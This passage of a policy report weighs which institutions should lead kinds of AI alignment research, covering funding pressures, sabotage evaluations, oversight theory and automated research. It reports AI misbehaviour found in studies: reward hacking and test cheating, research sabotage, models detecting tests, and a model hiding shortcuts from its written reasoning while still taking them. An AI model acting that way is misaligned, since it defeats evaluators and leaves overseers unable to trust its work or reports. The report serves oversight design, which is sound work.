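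Burnham seems to have expected to be called alarmist, since he told the MPs that it was not "all doom". A sceptic could still object that the directors gave no probability for their forecast, and that "could" and "highly uncertain" allow almost any outcome. The directors' claim about missing evidence is easier to test, because a developer that disagrees can publish the evidence. Some commentary focused on the politics, such as Barker's (2026) *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, which asked what the prime minister could achieve before the G20 meets in November 2027.

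The letter is some evidence against capture by industry, because AISI relies on companies for access and still said publicly that their safety methods fall short. But companies are less likely to restrict that access over a general criticism of the field than over a harsh assessment of one company's unreleased model. The letter is weaker evidence of independence from ministers, since its warning suited a prime minister who wanted AI at the top of his agenda. A letter that embarrassed the government would be a better test of that independence.

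The letter may also change AISI's role. Burnham announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and offered the institute's help to other countries. If those standards become binding, companies will have reason to treat AISI's researchers as regulators, even if Parliament never gives them any powers.

### Lobbying, contracts and grants

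Companies and universities also have political ties. In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. The following February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A company that spends this much on politics has an interest in which of its safety findings lawmakers read and when they read them.

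Government contracts put a different pressure on companies. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. After Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which the military could use its models, the department moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the two have fought in court since. Even if a company's alignment researchers have no part in such a dispute, their managers will think about it before publishing a result that could annoy the same customer.

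University alignment researchers who rely on federal grants can lose their funding for reasons unrelated to their research. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands over how it was run. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but by then scientists who had no part in the dispute had gone months without funding.

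Independent institutes increasingly work for regulators. SecureBio (2026) reports winning a European contract to build biological tests, as part of a group led by the alignment institute FAR.AI, after an earlier contract from the American testing centre. Technopolis Group, another contractor, helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers and is now designing tests to support enforcement. Such groups gain influence over how governments judge models, but also a client they will not want to lose. METR tries to limit a similar dependence on companies by refusing payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to their models.

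## Which research suits which kind of institution

Companies depend on customers, public laboratories on ministers, universities on grant committees, and independent institutes on a few donors or clients. Since no institution can avoid all such dependence, it makes sense to give each piece of research to one that has the means to do it and whose dependence will harm the work least.

### Six criteria and eight kinds of work

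An institution can't do a piece of research without the depth of access and computing power that the work requires, however good its staff are.

Public funds achieve most on research that companies would otherwise neglect. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that safety work inside a company will always struggle to compete with projects that more obviously make money. Independence from the developer matters when officials or customers will use the result to judge the developer's model.

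Public laboratories are well suited to research that requires secret intelligence, because only governments have it. They are less suited to research that takes ten years, because ministers often change a laboratory's mandate sooner than that.

| Work | Access needed | Would companies do it anyway? | Independence from the developer | Secret information | Time to results | Computing cost | Best lead |
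|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment evaluations of unreleased models | Written reasoning; versions without safeguards | Yes, but as their own judges | Essential | Sometimes | Weeks | Moderate | Government institute |
| Replication of company safety claims | Whatever the company used | Rarely | Essential | Rarely | Months | Moderate to high | Government and independent institutes, separately |
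| Interpretability | Weights; an open model often suffices | Partly | Helpful | No | Years | Low to moderate | Universities |
| Changes to training methods | Training data and checkpoints | Yes | Needed for the final check | No | Weeks to months | High | Companies |
| Mathematical theory | None at first | Rarely | Helpful | No | Years | Low | Universities and independent institutes |
| Shared tools and datasets | Answers | Sometimes | Helpful | Rarely | Months, then upkeep | Low | Government institute |
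| Comparison of failures across companies | Equal access to several companies' models | Rarely | Essential | Sometimes | Months | Moderate | Government institute |
| Measurement standards | Answers | Yes, but they gain from lenient ones | Essential | Rarely | Years | Low | Standards agency |

Government institutes have the best claim to evaluate unreleased models, because ministers need a warning before release and companies share such models with very few outsiders. The institutes are also well placed to compare failures across companies. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, which was useful, but either could have stopped at any time. A public laboratory that had agreements with every developer could give all their models the same test each year.

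It is less clear which institution best suits interpretability. Anthropic does a great deal of it and has the strongest models to study. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that the field may suit academics particularly well, since developing better techniques doesn't require the largest models and the work produces publishable papers. Universities could develop the methods on open models, and companies could check whether they still work on the companies' own models. Strauss and colleagues describe a similar pattern in neural networks and reinforcement learning, where academics often established the basic concepts and companies refined them.

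Shared tools need an owner who will maintain them for years without charging users. A foundation could do this just as well as a government. Measurement standards cost little to develop, but companies take a long time to agree on them, and a standards agency such as NIST already knows how to help rivals reach agreement.

### Checking a claim that a model does not sabotage research

Suppose a company says that its new model sabotages fewer than one in 1,000 of the research tasks it receives. An evaluator would need about 3,000 independent runs without sabotage to support that claim with 95% confidence (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Repeating one scenario 3,000 times would not be enough, because the model might sabotage only other kinds of task.

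A government institute should lead this work. AISI has already built a simulated workplace for such tests and has agreements with several developers. The company should provide the exact version that does its research, with full written reasoning and without filters. Only the company has records of the model's real work, so it should also search them for sabotage. An evaluator embedded in the company could then suppress the model's recognition of tests and rerun the most important scenarios.

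A second team, perhaps from METR, should write its own scenarios and grade the results its own way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment claims need several teams trying to break them, because the worst case matters most. Mainstream AI research mostly reports average performance and gets little independent checking.

The second team helps only if its mistakes differ from the first team's. If each team's grader missed 30% of sabotaged tasks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% of the sabotaged tasks would be missed by both. If both teams used the same language model as a grader, nearly 30% could be missed by both.

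If the company led the test, it would choose the scenarios and decide when to end it. A university would probably have to wait until the model was on sale, and would then see only its answers. An independent institute could lead if it had the access, but the company should not choose and pay it. Kalkar and colleagues compare that arrangement to the one with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

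The government institute could still lose access, as AISI did in autumn 2026. A second evaluator in another country would make the check less vulnerable to one government's decision.

### A theory of supervising more capable systems

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why scalable oversight is hard even if the supervised system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Many research judgements have no clear test of a right answer, and people make systematic errors in them. If developers train a system to win reviewers' approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers don't notice.

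Evidence from several experiments is also hard to combine. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would mislead only once in ten billion cases. But if all ten assume that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, and there is a 5% chance that this is false, they may all be wrong together, so the chance of a disastrous mistake could be about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine such related evidence.

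An independent institute with several years of secure funding should lead this theoretical work, alongside universities. The work requires time, specialists from several fields and the freedom to announce that a popular method can't work. It doesn't require classified intelligence or, at first, access to any company's model weights. Irving and his co-founders set up Resolution largely to do this kind of work.

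Companies should let theorists test their ideas on the strongest models, since a debate method that works with a weak debater may fail with a very persuasive one. Governments should fund part of the research and employ a few people who can judge its results, because a minister may one day have to decide whether a proof about an idealised system is relevant to a real one.

A company running this research would have good reason to favour methods that help with its next model, and might be slow to accept a proof that its own approach will eventually fail. A government institute would suit the work better, but it can lose its theorists. Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the four AISI researchers who worked on the paper, helped found Resolution the month after it appeared. A single university group would be more stable, but its students need to publish regularly, which encourages them to pick problems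 they can finish within a year or two.

### How a training change affects honesty

A company might want to reward its model for giving shorter answers but worry that this will make the model less honest. To find out, it can train two copies of one checkpoint on the same data, giving the new reward to only one. It should repeat this several times, because training runs can differ by chance.

The researchers then ask each model factual questions in a neutral way, to learn what it believes. They repeat the questions with the model under pressure, for example from a manager who wants a particular answer. A model that answers correctly the first time and falsely the second has probably lied. If the copies with the new reward do this more often, the new reward has made the model less honest.

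The company should lead, because it has the checkpoint and training data and can cancel the change. A university could first run a cheaper version on a small open model to find out which effects to look for. A government or independent institute should write the final honesty test and keep it from the people who train the model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same safeguard when AI agents developed training methods for them. They scored each method on three to five tests that the agents knew about and kept another test hidden. The best methods also did better than the untrained model on the hidden test. When the agents had only one known test to improve on, the gains did not carry over.

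Without a hidden test, the company's engineers would see the honesty score after every run and keep the versions that scored well. They could end up with a model that is good at the test but no more honest. When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the model likewise mentioned its shortcuts less but kept taking them.

If a university led the experiment, it might get an answer that is right for a small model but wrong for a large one, and it wouldn't know which rewards companies are considering. A government institute would need the company's training system to do the experiment properly, and might finish after the model was already on sale.

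### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few surveys to rank alignment topics. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 rated topics from a list of 105 between December 2024 and March 2025. They scored a topic from 1 to 5 on its importance for preventing severe harm. They also scored its tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

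| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Most ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 15 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
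| Training a model to imitate a person assisted by weaker models | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

The last two topics in the table are forms of scalable oversight, which respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million. General theory about how neural networks learn also came near the bottom, which supports giving it to an institute with more money and time. Evaluations ranked well and suit a small public laboratory better, since the US Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year.

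The rankings are fragile. Only three or four people rated some of the leading topics, and the two-year limit disadvantages theory by design. About half of the respondents who described their jobs were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. The survey is also nearly two years old.

The respondents wanted funders of work on monitoring AI agents to favour arrangements outside direct government control, because the same tools could easily be used for surveillance. That is a good reason to have an independent institute develop monitoring methods, even if a government pays. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended subsidised access to frontier models for researchers. The web edition, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey*, urges Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to fund the most promising topics directly.

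*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a more recent list, does not rank its priorities. On loss of control, it calls for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, with secure access for independent testers. It also calls for research to verify the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. Universities could develop verification methods on open models, but only insiders or embedded evaluators could check the systems that companies use.

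### Published proposals and where they clash

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to become the centre of a British AI-testing industry. Inspect, its free testing software, could become the standard tool for companies and public bodies. AISI would also help set competence standards for testers of AI in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker on technical questions because AISI belongs to neither AI superpower. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate.

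Kalkar and colleagues, who write about independent verifiers of AI systems, would separate the jobs much more strictly. Legislators and standards bodies would write the rules, and licensed organisations would run the evaluations. Another body would license those organisations but not evaluate any AI itself. Regulators and courts would treat the findings as evidence and decide what to do about them.

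Companies would have to pay into a common fund but could not choose their evaluator. American drug companies have similarly paid fees towards the review of their medicines since 1992. Part of the fund would pay for replication, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of the necessary bodies don't exist yet.

The two plans would conflict if AISI both wrote the requirements for testers and tested models under them. The same problem arises in the United States, where a draft bill from June 2026 would have the Commerce Department's testing centre license evaluators. Under Kalkar and colleagues' principles, the centre would then have to stop evaluating models.

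Strict separation is right for audits, in which a company passes or fails. It would harm research, because people learn to write good tests by running them and seeing how they go wrong. A centre with a $10 million budget is also too small to split. A government institute could reasonably design tests, publish research and advise on standards, as long as someone else decides which companies and evaluators qualify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan partly does this by leaving certification to the accreditation service.

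A third proposal relies less on outsiders. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that companies should coordinate their safety research so that competition doesn't drive them to lower their safety standards. The Singapore Consensus makes a related comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Such cooperation would help companies share methods and report new failures quickly. It would do little to verify a company's claims about its own model, since an agreement among developers gives the public no independent check.

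### What smaller countries can do

A country without a frontier developer may struggle to get early access to the strongest models. Australia, for example, announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding. If the institute repeated AISI's tests, it would probably do so later and with less access.

Safety testing in many languages is a better niche. The Singapore Consensus lists it among the persistent gaps in research, and the African-language tests that Segun and colleagues propose would help fill this gap. Native speakers can write these tests without access to a model's weights. For alignment, the tests should cover more than offensive answers. They could check whether an agent respects the limits of a task when its instructions are in Swahili, or whether it is more likely to deceive someone who writes in Khmer.

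A small institute can also write private tests and run them on every major model after release. Developers can't easily train a model to pass questions they have never seen. If ten countries each kept 200 questions secret, they would have 2,000 in total, and a leak in one country would spoil only 200 of them.

Open models are also good enough for much interpretability research and for replicating other people's results. According to the Singapore Consensus, they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Replication rarely brings academics much credit, so a modest government programme to fund it could make a real difference.

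### When AI agents do the research

Some alignment research has become cheap, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results, and each method got about half an hour of training on a single chip.

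An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a full search by five agents cost at most $960, not counting the chips. Chen and colleagues also paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, for up to eight hours each, so one proposal could cost $1,200. The agents found a better method for each of the seven failures on which people had submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

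The comparison favors the agents because the people could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, a university or a small country could afford this kind of search, which would make staff numbers matter less.

Another part of the study depended on a private Anthropic checkpoint, so no outsider could have done it without access. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for this checkpoint, an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Chen and colleagues also expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days, and studying those will take much longer and costlier runs.

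Automating research makes computing power and model access more important, at least where a test can measure success, and this benefits companies most. A government that wants its institute to keep up should spend a larger share of any new money on computing and secure access to models, even if that means hiring fewer people to run experiments.

People will still need to choose the tests and judge the results. Chen and colleagues caught AI agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky score. They could recognise the cheating because they had set clear rules and measurable goals. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that has neither. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

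Universities may be slow to prepare for this change. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, while academics were systematically sceptical. The academics' doubts may be a useful check on the companies' enthusiasm, but a department that plans as if those doubts are correct may not ask for the computing power it will need.

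Automation could also make institutions less independent of one another. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with the same weights and training are likely to make related mistakes. If AISI, METR and three universities all used Claude agents to check a claim about Claude, their five confirmations might be worth little more than one. They should use models from different developers, including open models, and have people check a random sample of the work.
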